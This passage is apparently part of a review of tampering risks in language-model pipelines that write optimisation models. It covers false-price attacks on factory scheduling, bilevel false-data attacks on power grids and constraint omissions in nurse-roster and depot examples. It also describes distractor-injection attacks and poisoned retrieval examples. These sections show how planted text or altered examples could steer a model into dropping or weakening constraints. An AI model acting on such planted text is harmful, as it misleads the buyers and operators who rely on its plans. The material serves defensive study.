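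Testing the first plan could not have revealed the missing cap, because the plan was correct. A company that reuses the model every month might not notice the omission until long after it had deleted the message that caused it. Finding the error in time would require checking the formulation itself.

### False prices in factory scheduling

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) measured how much false price data cost factories that shift their electricity use to cheap hours. Their basic scheduling problem is an LP that chooses the power level for each hour of the next day. The constraints limit the power level, how fast it can change and how much product the factory can store, and they fix total daily production. The factory plans with forecast prices but pays the real ones, like the buyer who plans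 with C at 11 and pays 14.

The simulated attacker altered the inputs, including wind and solar forecasts, to a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices. It could not set the prices directly. An "untargeted" attack pushed the price forecast as far as it could from the original. A "mirror" attack pushed it towards an upside-down version of the day's prices, so that expensive hours looked cheap. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person could notice attacks larger than roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

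They simulated four industrial processes for November 2024. The mirror attack had these effects:

| Process | Saving from flexible scheduling | Cost of attack at size 0.1 | Cost of attack at size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Water electrolysis | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

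An attack of size 0.1 reduced the factories' savings by only about 4–7%. At size 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better running at constant power, but a person looking at the altered forecasts could easily have noticed the attack.

The untargeted attack distorted the price forecasts two to three times as much as the mirror attack, yet it cost the factories less. Kortmann and Cramer explain this with critical regions. A critical region is a set of objective coefficients that all lead to the same optimal plan, like the prices of 11.50 and above for supplier C. False prices in the same region as the true prices change the reported cost but not the schedule.

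The untargeted attack tended to move the whole day's prices up or down together. Kortmann and Cramer liken this to multiplying the objective by a constant, which never changes the optimal plan. A more exact reason is that total consumption in the basic model is fixed, so adding the same amount to every hour's price raises the cost of every schedule equally. The mirror attack changed which hours looked cheap, so it moved the schedule to other corners more often.

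In summer, flexible scheduling remained profitable even under the largest mirror attack, but in winter the savings fell to about zero. Solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern, which was hard for the attack to reverse.

These results are fairly reassuring for factories, but less so for modelling pipelines. The attacker had the unusual advantage of full knowledge of the forecasting network, but it had to work through that network and chose its target by a simple rule. Kortmann and Cramer expect that better-designed attacks could do more damage. Someone who plants a sentence in a purchasing document can target a single price, and cutting C's recorded price by 21% raised the buyer's true cost by 9%. However, a buyer who knows the market may spot a wrong price more easily than a slightly altered wind forecast.

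### Attackers who plan around the solver

A well-informed attacker can work out in advance how the solver will respond to each possible lie and choose the most profitable one. Researchers in power-system security describe this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

    maximise over d    F(x*(d))
    subject to         d stays within the attacker's limits
                       x*(d) minimises the defender's cost, given data altered by d

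Here d is the change to the data, x*(d) is the plan the defender's solver returns, and F is the attacker's payoff from that plan. The limits on d usually represent what the attacker can alter without anyone noticing.

Supplier A could use the table of defect limits to solve a small version. If the buyer would question any limit above 28, A should claim 28, which raises its order from 300 to 400. If the buyer would accept anything up to 40, A should claim 32, which brings its order to the cap of 600. A higher claim would add risk without adding sales.

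In power systems, the defender's problem is usually to meet demand at the lowest cost within the limits of generators and lines. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) describes the closest match to bound loosening, an attack that falsifies the ratings for how much power each line can carry. The attacker chooses false ratings that will overload lines as much as possible when the operator uses them to minimise cost. This can raise costs and cause lines to shut down, with a risk of wider failures. The attacker needs detailed knowledge, including the grid's layout, the generators' costs and capacities, and the true line limits.

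Other attackers falsify demand at different points in the grid. *Evaluating Power System Vulnerability to False Data Injection Attacks via Scalable Optimization* (2016) builds on an earlier demonstration that false demand data can overload a chosen line in a standard 24-node test system. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) applies the method to grids that must keep working after any single component fails, and caps the percentage change at each point to avoid detection. *A Bilevel Optimization Framework for Adversarial Control of Gas Pipeline Operations* (2025) uses the same structure for false pressure readings in gas networks.

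The attacker may also be a legitimate participant, like the supplier in the purchasing problem. *Detecting Shared Data Manipulation in Distributed Optimization Algorithms* (Alkhraijah, Harris and colleagues, 2023) considers several grid regions that compute a joint schedule by exchanging data. One region sends false values, for example to have its own generators run more. It chooses these values by solving a bilevel problem whose lower level models its neighbours' optimal responses. If it knows which test a detector uses, it can add passing that test as a constraint.

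These problems are harder to solve than the defender's LP. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (2022) points out that the attacker's problem may be non-convex even when the defender's is convex, so a search can get stuck on a mediocre attack. A common approach replaces the defender's problem with its optimality conditions, which are equations and inequalities that only an optimal plan satisfies. When both the attacker's and the defender's problems are linear, as in the simplest version that Alkhraijah and colleagues study, the result is a single MILP.

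This shortcut can exclude the most damaging attack, according to *Vulnerability Analysis of Power Systems* (2015), because no optimality conditions hold when the false data leave the defender with no feasible plan. *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Integrated Electricity-Gas Systems* (2023) gives a small example with two locations and a line between them that can carry 2 MW. The attacker makes demand at the first location look like 2.5 MW instead of 3.5 MW. The generator there cannot run below 5 MW, so at least 2.5 MW would have to leave through the line. The operator has to shut the generator down, and the total cost is $2,110, which is higher than the cost of the worst attack that the standard method finds.

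In the purchasing problem, a false defect limit below 14 would leave no feasible plan, since even the order with the fewest expected defects has 14. A careful buyer would stop and investigate. A pipeline that automatically repairs its code might instead weaken or remove constraints until the solver returned an answer. The buyer would then receive a plan based on a formulation that neither the buyer nor the attacker had chosen.

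### From false numbers to planted sentences

All of these models assume that the attacker can write false numbers directly into the defender's data. In a modelling pipeline, the attacker writes a sentence, and its effect depends on how a language model processes it. Optimisation theory can't predict whether the language model will copy the false limit, ignore it, send the buyer a question about it or drop the constraint altogether.

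The attacker's expected gain is roughly the chance that the language model writes the change, times the chance that nobody then catches it, times the gain from the altered plan. The calculations for the purchasing problem give only the last factor. The first has to come from experiments with language models. A false defect limit of 32 or more would bring supplier A 3,000 in extra revenue, but if the language model copied it only one time in ten, the expected gain would be at most 300.

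The false data in the power-system models mostly alters numbers in a fixed formulation, whereas planted text can also lead a language model to leave out a constraint or add a new one. An attacker who plants text may also need less knowledge. Supplier A cannot work out that 32 is the best false limit without knowing its rivals' prices, but it would get the same order by claiming a limit of 40 or no limit at all.

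## What tampering does to integer models for scheduling and logistics

In the purchasing problem, the buyer can order any quantity from each supplier. Other decisions are yes or no, such as whether a company opens a depot or whether a nurse works a shift. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) represents these choices with variables that must equal 0 or 1. As with supplier C's price, a false number may not change the plan until it passes a threshold.

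### Choosing a depot

Suppose a company must deliver 200 units from two depots, North and South. Using North costs 500 plus 4 per unit, and using South costs 300 plus 6 per unit. Let x_N and x_S be the quantities shipped, and let y_N and y_S equal 1 if the company opens the depot and 0 if it does not:

    minimise    500 y_N + 300 y_S + 4 x_N + 6 x_S
    subject to  x_N + x_S = 200
                x_N ≤ 200 y_N
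                x_S ≤ 200 y_S
                x_N, x_S ≥ 0
                y_N, y_S equal to 0 or 1

The second and third constraints are linking constraints, which tie shipments to the decision to open a depot, so that a closed depot ships nothing and an open one ships at most its capacity of 200 units.

North alone costs 1,300 and South alone costs 1,500. Using both costs at least 1,600, so the solver chooses North. Now suppose planted text leads the pipeline to record a higher fixed cost for North:

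| North's recorded fixed cost | Depot chosen | Reported cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (correct) | North | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 699 | North | 1,499 | 1,300 |
| 701 | South | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 750 | South | 1,500 | 1,500 |

A false number below 700 changes only the reported cost. If it is above 700, the company loses 200 and its invoices match the plan, as with the false price for supplier B.

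### Why shadow prices fail

With whole-number variables, a small change in a limit can sharply change both the plan and its cost. Raising the required delivery from 199 units to 200 adds 4 to the cost. Raising it from 200 to 201 adds 306, because North is full and the company has to open South for a single unit. An outsider who inflated the order by one unit could therefore make the company pay for a depot it does not need.

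*A Unified Framework for Multistage and Multilevel Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) describes this relationship with a value function, which gives the optimal cost for each possible set of constraint limits. In an LP, shadow prices are the slopes of that function. In the depot problem, the function jumps just above 200 units, so no slope can predict the cost of the next unit.

For this reason, Gurobi's solver does not provide shadow prices for models with integer variables. Gurobi's *Why can't I get the Pi values for a MIP problem* describes a workaround, fixing the integer variables at their best values and solving the remaining LP, but warns that the results reveal very little about what happens if those variables change. Here the workaround would fix South as closed, the decision that the 201st unit reverses.

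The usual alternative is to change a number and solve the model again. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Deza, Badilla and Dey, 2026) describes a faster test. A MILP solver splits the problem into a tree of cases, and the method reuses the tree from the original solve to calculate a lower bound on the new optimal cost. For changes to a single number, this bound was typically within a small fraction of a percent of the optimal cost. The method found it at least 2,000 times faster than Gurobi found an equally good one.

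A reviewer could use such a method to see how much each number in a formulation affects the optimal cost, but a change that barely affects the cost can still greatly change the plan. When North's recorded fixed cost rises from 699 to 701, the optimal cost rises by only 1, yet all 200 units move to the other depot. Deza and colleagues can sometimes also prove that a yes-or-no decision stays the same. That proof needs a good estimate of the new optimal cost, and in their experiments they supplied the exact value.

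### The optimality gap

MILP solvers often stop before they have proved that a plan is exactly optimal. While a solver searches, it keeps the cost of the best plan found so far, z_P, and a lower bound on the cost of any plan, z_D. For a minimisation problem, the relative gap between them is:

    gap = |z_P − z_D| / |z_P|

By default, Gurobi stops once the gap is below 0.0001, or 0.01%, and reports the result as optimal, according to its *Parameter Reference*. *List of options* gives the same default for the open-source solver HiGHS, as does FICO for its commercial solver, Xpress. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* states that a plan reported this way may not be the exact optimum.

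In the depot problem, a gap of 0.01% of the cost is 0.13, which is too small to explain a loss of 200. In a distribution network that costs 10 million a year, the same percentage is 1,000, so two runs of the correct model could return different plans with costs up to about 1,000 apart. If a false price raised the true cost by 800, nobody could tell from the total alone. The gap cannot explain a violated constraint, however, because the returned plan must satisfy every constraint to within a much smaller tolerance.

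Gaps can be far larger on hard problems. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 planning tasks drawn from operations research papers, includes 900 large test cases with reference solutions from Gurobi, which was allowed one hour on one processor core. In 471 cases the solver ran out of time before proving its plan optimal, and the median gap among these was 24.3%. A company would probably use more computing power, and the solver does report that it stopped early. But with a gap that large, a reviewer could easily mistake a loss of several percent from tampering for the effect of an incomplete search.

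### Removing a linking constraint

If the pipeline omits North's linking constraint, the solver returns a plan that ships all 200 units from North while keeping North closed. Nobody can carry out this plan, which has a reported cost of 800. The attack is clumsy because a 38% fall in cost should attract attention. If the staff opened North anyway, they would pay 1,300 and have the correct plan.

Omitting South's linking constraint instead would do more harm. South then appears to cost 1,200, which is 100 less than North, so the solver ships everything from South. If the report lists shipments but not which depots are open, the plan looks normal, and the company opens South and pays 1,500.

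An attacker might also disable a linking constraint by making its coefficient very large. By default, HiGHS treats a value within 0.000001 of a whole number as whole. If the coefficient in North's constraint were 200 million instead of 200, y_N = 0.000001 would permit the full shipment while adding almost nothing to the cost. Solvers often tighten such coefficients before solving, so this would not always work. But modellers often put an arbitrarily large number in linking constraints, so a reviewer may not suspect one.

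A pipeline can also lose the constraint that y_N equal 0 or 1. Peran and colleagues report that language models often omit it. If the coefficient were 1,000 and this constraint were missing, the solver would open one-fifth of North and report a cost of 900.

### A rest rule in a nurse roster

Suppose a ward needs one nurse on each of two consecutive shifts. The permanent nurse costs 200 per shift, and an agency charges 300 per shift and can send a different person each time. With p for the permanent nurse and a for the agency, the model is:

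    minimise    200 (p_1 + p_2) + 300 (a_1 + a_2)
    subject to  p_1 + a_1 = 1
                p_2 + a_2 = 1
                p_1 + p_2 ≤ 1
                all variables equal to 0 or 1

The third constraint is the rest rule, which stops the permanent nurse from working both shifts. The ward therefore needs one nurse of each kind, at a cost of 500. Without the rule, the permanent nurse takes both shifts and the cost falls to 400.

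A missing rest constraint is easy to see in a roster with two shifts but hard to see in a large one. A hospital with 300 nurses and three shifts a day has 84 shifts in four weeks, so the model contains 24,900 rest constraints, 83 for each nurse. If each shift needs 60 nurses at 200 each, the wage bill is about 1 million. The solver's default optimality gap is then about 100, the same as the saving from one missing rest constraint, so a reviewer could not detect the omission from the total cost.

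The violation would not be obvious in the roster either. If the roster has one row per day, the night shift might be at the end of one row and the morning shift at the start of the next. Dropping the rule for everyone would probably produce many double shifts and prompt complaints, but an exception for one nurse on one night might produce only one. A short program that checked the roster against the hospital's own copy of the rule would find the violation immediately.

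### Turning a rule into a penalty

Modellers often allow a plan to break a rule at a price. This is useful when the ward is short of staff, because the solver can return an imperfect roster instead of none. The rest rule becomes:

    p_1 + p_2 ≤ 1 + s,    s ≥ 0

Here s measures the violation, and the objective gains a penalty of w·s. Breaking the rule saves 100 in wages, so the optimal schedule follows the rule when the weight w is above 100 and breaks it when w is below 100. At w = 50, the permanent nurse works both shifts and the solver returns an objective value of 450, made up of 400 in wages and a penalty of 50.

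An attacker who lowered the weight would leave the rule in the model but make it ineffective, much as a false defect limit of 40 does in the purchasing problem. The right weight also depends on other numbers. A weight of 200 works while the agency charges 300, but if the agency raises its price to 450, breaking the rule saves 250, so the solver will break it.

*FrontierOR* contains an extreme case that arose without an attacker. In a task with uncertain data, DeepSeek-R1 wrote constraints that three variables could satisfy, but it penalized only two of them in the objective. The solver could use the third to avoid the intended penalty entirely. The program reported an objective of −9,274.33, but the benchmark's independent checker exposed the error by recalculating the objective for the same decisions as −8,385.74.

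### Adding contradictory constraints

If a planted rule instead requires the permanent nurse to work both shifts, no roster can satisfy both it and the rest rule, so the solver reports that the model is infeasible. HiGHS can also identify a small set of conflicting constraints and bounds, as documentation from GAMS, a maker of modelling software, shows. Here the set would contain the rest rule and the planted rule, and a person would have to decide which one was false.

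This attack can interrupt planning, but it doesn't get a supplier a larger order. The user notices it immediately unless an automatic repair step removes the genuine rule.

Some contradictions leave the model feasible. Suppose the planted rule requires the permanent nurse to work both shifts or neither (p_1 = p_2). The rest rule prevents her from working both, so she works neither, and the agency covers both shifts for 600. This doubles the agency's revenue, and the solver still reports the plan as optimal.

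Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake in a *FrontierOR* delivery task. Its constraints required each customer in every pair to come before the other whenever a vehicle travelled directly between them. This ruled out all direct trips between customers, but the integer model still had a solution, which cost 78% more than Gurobi's reference plan.

Accidental modelling errors are sometimes easy to notice. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), language models wrote 162 scheduling models, of which 58 returned the reference objective. Most of the others crashed. Only 17 ran to completion with a wrong or missing result, and for 14 of these the solver either found no schedule within 60 seconds or proved the model infeasible. None returned a valid schedule that was worse than the reference.

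In a different set of problems, whose descriptions list 4 to 10 constraints, *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that language models often encoded most of the constraints but missed some. This failure was harder to notice because the solver still reported an optimal solution.

### Constraints that language models omit without an attacker

*FrontierOR* examines these omissions in detail. Its developers gave 12 language models written descriptions of the tasks, without the mathematical formulations, and asked for complete programs. They checked each plan with a separate program. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that ran on a small test case in 99% of tasks, but the programs returned feasible plans for only 69% of the large cases. Time limits caused some of the failures.

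Errors in specifying constraints made up 39.1% of the errors in Claude Opus 4.6's programs and between 34.8% and 45.7% for three weaker models. These figures include constraints that were present but wrong. For Claude Fable 5, ordinary programming errors were the largest group, at 32.0%. All of these percentages are approximate, because AI agents classified the errors after a human expert reviewed 50 examples.

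*ConstraintBench* (2026) found related failures when language models wrote plans directly, without a solver, recording 4,314 constraint violations in 1,200 attempts. Those results suggest which rules a language model tends to overlook, but they cannot show which constraints it would leave out of a formulation.

| Constraint | What can happen without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A depot ships more than it can hold | Omitted in *FrontierOR* programs |
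| Flow conservation | Goods appear or vanish between locations | Omitted in *FrontierOR* programs |
| Limit on the first period | A generator starts up too fast | Omitted in a *FrontierOR* program |
| Rest between shifts | A nurse works two shifts in a row | Violated in *ConstraintBench* plans |
| Delivery window | A vehicle arrives too early or too late | Violated in *ConstraintBench* plans |

Qwen3.8-Max made the first-period error in a power-station task. It limited how quickly each generator's output could rise from one period to the next, but did not apply the limit to the first period, when every generator started from zero. One plan therefore had an initial output of 166.88 where the limit was 140. A nurse roster could have the same flaw if its rest rule did not account for the last shift of the previous month.

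In *FrontierOR*, adding the correct formulation to the prompts for five strong models on 50 tasks did not raise the average share of feasible plans, which fell from 48.7% to 46.4%. A company that approves a formulation therefore still needs to check that the program enforces it.

Feedback from the independent checker seems more useful. On the benchmark's hard tasks, three systems repeatedly revised a program using its test results, including reports of broken constraints. The share of feasible plans on new test cases rose from 65% to between 89% and 96%, though some of that gain may have come from better search methods.

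## Benchmark tests with irrelevant text and altered problem descriptions

Language models leave out constraints even when nobody has tampered with the problem description. Researchers study what makes a description hard to formulate mathematically by changing one feature of the text in problems with known answers and comparing the scores. Most of these tests involve no attacker, so they measure how often a language model makes mistakes, not how easily someone could steer it.

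### Rewording, fixed costs and extra constraints

In *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates problems from ten standard classes. Five are linear programs: inventory, portfolio allocation, production, transportation and pollution control. The other five need whole-number variables: the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities), the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit), bin packing, job-shop scheduling and minimum-cost network flow. The software draws the numbers at random, computes the optimum with a solver and puts the numbers into a written description.

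The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, and counted an answer as correct if its objective value was within 0.1% of the optimum. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 80% of the hardest travelling salesman problems when it wrote code for a solver, but only 2% when it had to work out the answers in text. The corresponding figures were 96% and 46% for the hardest knapsack problems, and 100% and 0% for the hardest network flow problems.

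Chen and colleagues then changed the descriptions in three ways. They plot the resulting accuracies and describe the differences in words, without percentages:

| Change to the description | Example from the travelling salesman problem | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harder wording, same numbers | "Shortest possible route" becomes "shortest Hamiltonian tour" | Stable |
| Constant added to the objective | The driver must travel 10 extra kilometres whatever the route | Negligible |
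| Simple constraints added | Two cities have no road between them, and the route must use exactly one of two other roads | Substantial drop |

Adding a constant cannot change the optimal plan because it raises every plan's objective value by the same amount, as adding 1 to all three suppliers' prices does. The language model still has to include the constant, since the grader checks the objective value. In one published example, the shortest tour is 384.8 kilometres long, and a program that omitted the extra 10 kilometres would be 2.5% off and would fail. The result therefore shows that the models can copy an additional number into the objective, but not that they resist objective reweighting. Reweighting changes how plans compare, as when the pipeline records supplier C's price as 11 instead of 14.

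The wording result is reassuring about awkward or technical language, but it has limits. The hardest version calls the task a "canonical TSP", using the standard abbreviation for the travelling salesman problem, which may have helped the models recognise it. All the versions also state the same facts. Chen and colleagues generated only ten problems for each class and size, so a modest drop in accuracy at any one size could go unnoticed. A model with a true accuracy of 74% would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

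The added constraints were mathematically simple and needed no new variables. In the knapsack problem, the hiker had to take exactly one of two items, and taking a third item reduced the bag's capacity by 2 kg. In the inventory problem, one day had a maximum order and another had a minimum stock level. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and found formulation errors, such as omitted constraints, which carried through to the solver.

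They suspect that language models rely on patterns from textbook problems, which are common in training data, and handle unfamiliar combinations of conditions less well. Scores on more realistic problems fit this explanation. With a solver, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 61% and 65% on IndustryOR, the set of real industrial cases.

A company's own rules are often additions of this kind, such as a defect limit in an otherwise standard purchasing problem, so a pipeline may be most likely to omit them. The same weakness could also hinder an attacker, because a false rule that caps supplier B at 300 units only works if the language model turns it into a constraint. Planted text that makes the model leave something out doesn't depend on the model adding a constraint.

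### Misleading columns in data tables

Many companies keep the numbers for a planning problem in tables, which usually hold more data than the problem needs. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra data confuses language models. They took 269 problems from NLP4LP, the OptiMUS team's benchmark, and 857 from another benchmark, Mamo, and split each into a description without numbers and a set of data tables. The language model had to write a formulation in AMPL, a modelling language that keeps the formulas in one file and the values in another. Unlike in OptiMUS, the language model reads the tables and writes the data file itself.

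In some versions, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant attributes to the tables. Their first additions had little effect, so they switched to attributes closer in meaning to the ones the problem needed. In the purchasing problem, an equivalent would be a column of target defect rates next to the measured ones. In other versions, the language model also had to calculate a missing number, such as profit from price and cost, or forecast it from past values.

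Their main score is zero if the formulation fails to run. Otherwise it is 1 minus the relative error in the objective value, with a minimum of zero. The table gives average scores on the full benchmark without and with the irrelevant attributes, for versions that required no calculation or forecast:

| Language model | NLP4LP | Mamo, easy problems | Mamo, complex problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 → 0.55 | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
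| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.39 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.14 |

No score improved, although two barely changed. Scores sometimes fell more when the language model also had to calculate a number. In that case, Claude Opus 4.6's score on NLP4LP fell from 0.55 to 0.38.

Results pooled across all the models and methods tell a different story:

| Task | Compiled | Exact objective value | Compiled without the exact value |
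|---|---|---|---|
| Tables only | 45% → 48% | 22% → 25% | 23% → 23% |
| Calculate a number | 42% → 43% | 8% → 10% | 34% → 33% |
| Forecast one number | 37% → 35% | 7% → 12% | 30% → 23% |
| Forecast several numbers | 41% → 38% | 8% → 11% | 33% → 27% |

The last column, the difference between the two before it, matters most for tampering because an attacker needs a formulation that runs but is wrong. Irrelevant attributes did not make such formulations more common. Liu and colleagues found that the attributes often led to formulas that refer to entities the files never define. This error stops the program, so the user would notice it.

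The scores also don't reliably show whether a formulation is safe. Without the defect limit, the purchasing plan costs 10,400 instead of 11,000, which would score 0.95. A second score counts the sets, parameters, variables, constraints and objectives in the formulation without checking their content. Raising supplier B's cap from 600 to 660 would leave that score unchanged.

Some of the figures for weaker models look unreliable. With the numbers left in the text, GPT-4o mini averages 0.82 on a 15% sample of the NLP4LP problems and 0.01 on the full set. At 0.82, the 40 or so sampled problems would add about 33 points to the full set's total, but that total is below 4. So the two runs must have differed in more than the choice of problems, perhaps in how the language model laid out its files.

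### Which errors affect the solver's answer

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, scored the parts of each formulation separately. They gave GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Math 7B, four problems: packing a knapsack, assigning aircraft to routes, planning a diet and scheduling aircraft landings. They used six different prompts and obtained 72 formulations.

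For constraints, recall is the share of required constraints that the formulation contains, and precision is the share of its constraints that belong there. A formulation of the purchasing problem that omitted only the defect limit would have perfect precision but imperfect recall. Refai and Ahmed scored the decision variables the same way. To detect wrong coefficients, they put 100 random sets of values into each constraint and its correct counterpart and measured how far the results differed. This measure, called constraint error, would reveal a defect rate recorded as 3% instead of 4%. They used a similar measure for the objective.

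Refai and Ahmed compared the scores with the optimality gap, the relative difference between the formulation's optimal value and the correct one. The gap tended to shrink as recall rose (a correlation of −0.39) and to grow with constraint error (0.92). They conclude that good solver results depend mainly on including every constraint and getting its numbers right, while surplus constraints and errors in the variables matter less. Tampering that deletes constraints or loosens bounds would therefore do the most damage.

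The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation of 0.92 probably depends heavily on one formulation. Llama's answer to one version of the aircraft assignment problem had a constraint error of 37.63 and a gap of 160, while no other recorded gap exceeded 1. The paper is also inconsistent about what constraint error measures. Its definition excludes missing constraints, but its discussion says leaving out an important constraint raises the error.

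In one aircraft assignment test, the language model left out two of the four required constraints, the capacity limits and the rule that assignments must be yes or no, but still reached the correct objective value. In a diet problem, GPT-5 recovered 40% of the constraints and also reached the correct value. The missing constraints did not change the optimal value with the numbers in those problems, so a benchmark that graded only the final value would have passed both formulations.

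Scoring the constraints separately catches these omissions, but only where a correct formulation already exists.

### Distracting tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, tested how well language models ignore unrelated material in tasks other than writing optimisation models. The models they studied write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They inserted an unrelated task, such as a logic puzzle or a competition mathematics problem, into the user's prompt, along with a hidden instruction to deal with it. This was a deliberate attack, unlike the surplus columns in *NLData2Opt*.

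The table shows how accurately two of the six models solved mathematics problems and chose and called software tools. Of the two tasks, tool use is more similar to what a modelling pipeline does.

| Inserted task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tools | DeepSeek-R1, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 96.1% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| Simple arithmetic | 74.4% | 2.2% | 53.7% | 38.4% |
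| Competition mathematics | 95.7% | 1.4% | 53.2% | 22.3% |
| Coding | 73.1% | 3.5% | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| Logic puzzle | 69.2% | Below 1% | 52.5% | 19.6% |
| Matching brackets | 94.8% | Below 1% | 53.2% | 44.2% |

The effect depended greatly on which type of task the researchers inserted. Across the five types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 81.4% on mathematics, a drop of about 17 points. But an attacker would not choose a type at random, and inserting logic puzzles lowered its score by 29 points. On tool use, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, and its worst result was 9.2%.

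All six models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current systems would perform. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on examples of the attack, which improved resistance to difficult distractors by more than 50 points. Greater size alone did not improve resistance. Qwen-3-8B generally lost more accuracy than the smaller Qwen-3-4B, although it had scored slightly higher on most of the tasks without distractors.

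### Errors in the benchmarks

All scores of this kind can be questioned because many of the reference answers are wrong. Xiao and colleagues checked the standard test sets and found errors in at least 26.4% of NL4Opt, or about 76 of its 289 problems. They also report a high error rate in IndustryOR, which they attribute to poor quality control.

If every error in NL4Opt made the reference answer wrong, a system that formulated every problem correctly would score at most 73.6%, but the best published result is 97.3%. That score may come from a corrected version of the test, the system may have reproduced some of the wrong answers, or many of the errors may not affect the final value. A reader can't interpret the score without knowing which version of the test the researchers used.

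Xiao and colleagues published cleaned datasets and a new leaderboard that compares methods using the same data and underlying language models. Another dataset, ReSocratic, contains the 605 problems that remained after several filters removed faulty ones. Corrections like these raise the score a perfect system could achieve, so results from before and after a correction are not comparable.

Wrong reference answers can also make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose misleading text lowers a system's true accuracy from 90% to 80%, and a quarter of the reference answers are wrong. If the grader rejects every correct answer to those problems, the measured accuracy falls from 67.5% to 60%, a loss of 7.5 points instead of the true 10.

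The distortion can also go the other way. If a problem and its wrong answer were in the training data, a language model might repeat that answer when given the original text but find the right one when the text changes. The grader would record this as a loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their source problems may have been in the training data.

*OPT-Engine* largely avoids wrong reference answers because a solver computes each answer from newly generated numbers. *NLData2Opt* is at greater risk of them because it takes its problems and expected answers from older benchmarks. To prepare the reference formulations, Liu and colleagues had language models revise any formulation whose result differed from the expected answer. If the expected answer was wrong, this step could have introduced an error into a correct formulation, although one of the prompts let the model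 report that the expected value was probably wrong.

### Average and worst-case errors

Even a benchmark with perfect reference answers would measure something different from resistance to attack. A benchmark averages over texts that its developers selected or generated, while an attacker looks for the single text that works best:

    average error     =  mean of L(t) over the texts t in the benchmark
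    worst-case error  =  maximum of L(t) over all texts t the attacker could write

Here L(t) is the chance that text t causes an error. For a particular attacker, L(t) should be the chance that t causes an error that helps the attacker, such as leaving out the buyer's defect limit.

An attack can have a low average success rate across wordings even if a few wordings almost always work. Suppose a false claim about the defect limit can take many wordings, and one in every hundred reliably makes the language model drop the constraint. A benchmark that used random wordings would report 99% resistance. But an attacker who could try 300 random wordings on its own copy of the system would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. A supplier that doesn't know the buyer's language model or prompt would have a lower chance of success, because a wording that worked in its own tests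 might fail on the buyer's system.

Low accuracy does not prove that an attacker could control the result, either. A pipeline that gets 40% of purchasing problems wrong might mostly produce programs that crash, or omit constraints that do not bind. Some of its errors would send supplier A's orders to a competitor, so supplier A benefits only if the text it injects makes a favourable error more likely.

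To measure that influence, researchers would need to run the same problem with and without the planted text and count how often one specific change occurs. If a pipeline dropped the defect limit in 10% of ordinary runs and 12% of runs with planted text, the text would account for about two percentage points. They would need nearly 4,000 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of distinguishing a difference this small from random variation.

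## Experiments on poisoned example formulations

Many pipelines show the language model worked examples from earlier problems along with the new problem. If an outsider alters one of these examples, the model may repeat the error in a new formulation even when the buyer's specification, emails and quotes are all genuine.

### Retrieval-augmented modelling

Roy (2025), in *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process*, built a simple pipeline for retrieval-augmented modelling, which works as follows:

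1. The store holds 500 solved problems, each with a written description and a Python program.
2. An embedding model turns every description, including that of the new problem, into a vector (a long list of numbers). Descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The pipeline finds the three stored problems whose vectors are closest to the new one.
4. A filter removes poor matches, and the remaining examples go into the prompt with the new problem.
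5. The language model writes a formulation and solver code.

The filter measures how close two vectors u and v are by their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. It accepts examples that score at least 0.88, rejects those below 0.70 and passes the rest to a language model to judge. The filter tests whether an example is relevant, not whether it is correct.

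Roy tested the pipeline with Qwen 3 30B, a medium-sized open model, on 25 problems from each of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 10 (40%) | 18 (72%) |
| Mamo, easy problems | 10 (40%) | 14 (56%) |
| Mamo, complex problems | 8 (32%) | 14 (56%) |

The number of correct answers across all 75 problems rose from 28 without retrieval to 46 with it, which is unlikely to be chance. Roy accepted answers within 5 of the true value without retrieval, but only within 0.001 with it. That should have favoured the version without retrieval, so the true gain may be larger. But stronger models may gain less, since Roy cites a score of 78% on NL4Opt for DeepSeek-R1 without this retrieval system.

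An example that can teach a language model to include a constraint can probably also teach it to leave one out.

The survey *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) lists OptiMUS-0.3, DRoC and LEAN-LLM-OPT as other systems that use retrieval. DRoC, which models vehicle routes, fetches solver documentation and code separately for each constraint, and LEAN-LLM-OPT fetches modelling templates and examples, according to *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026).

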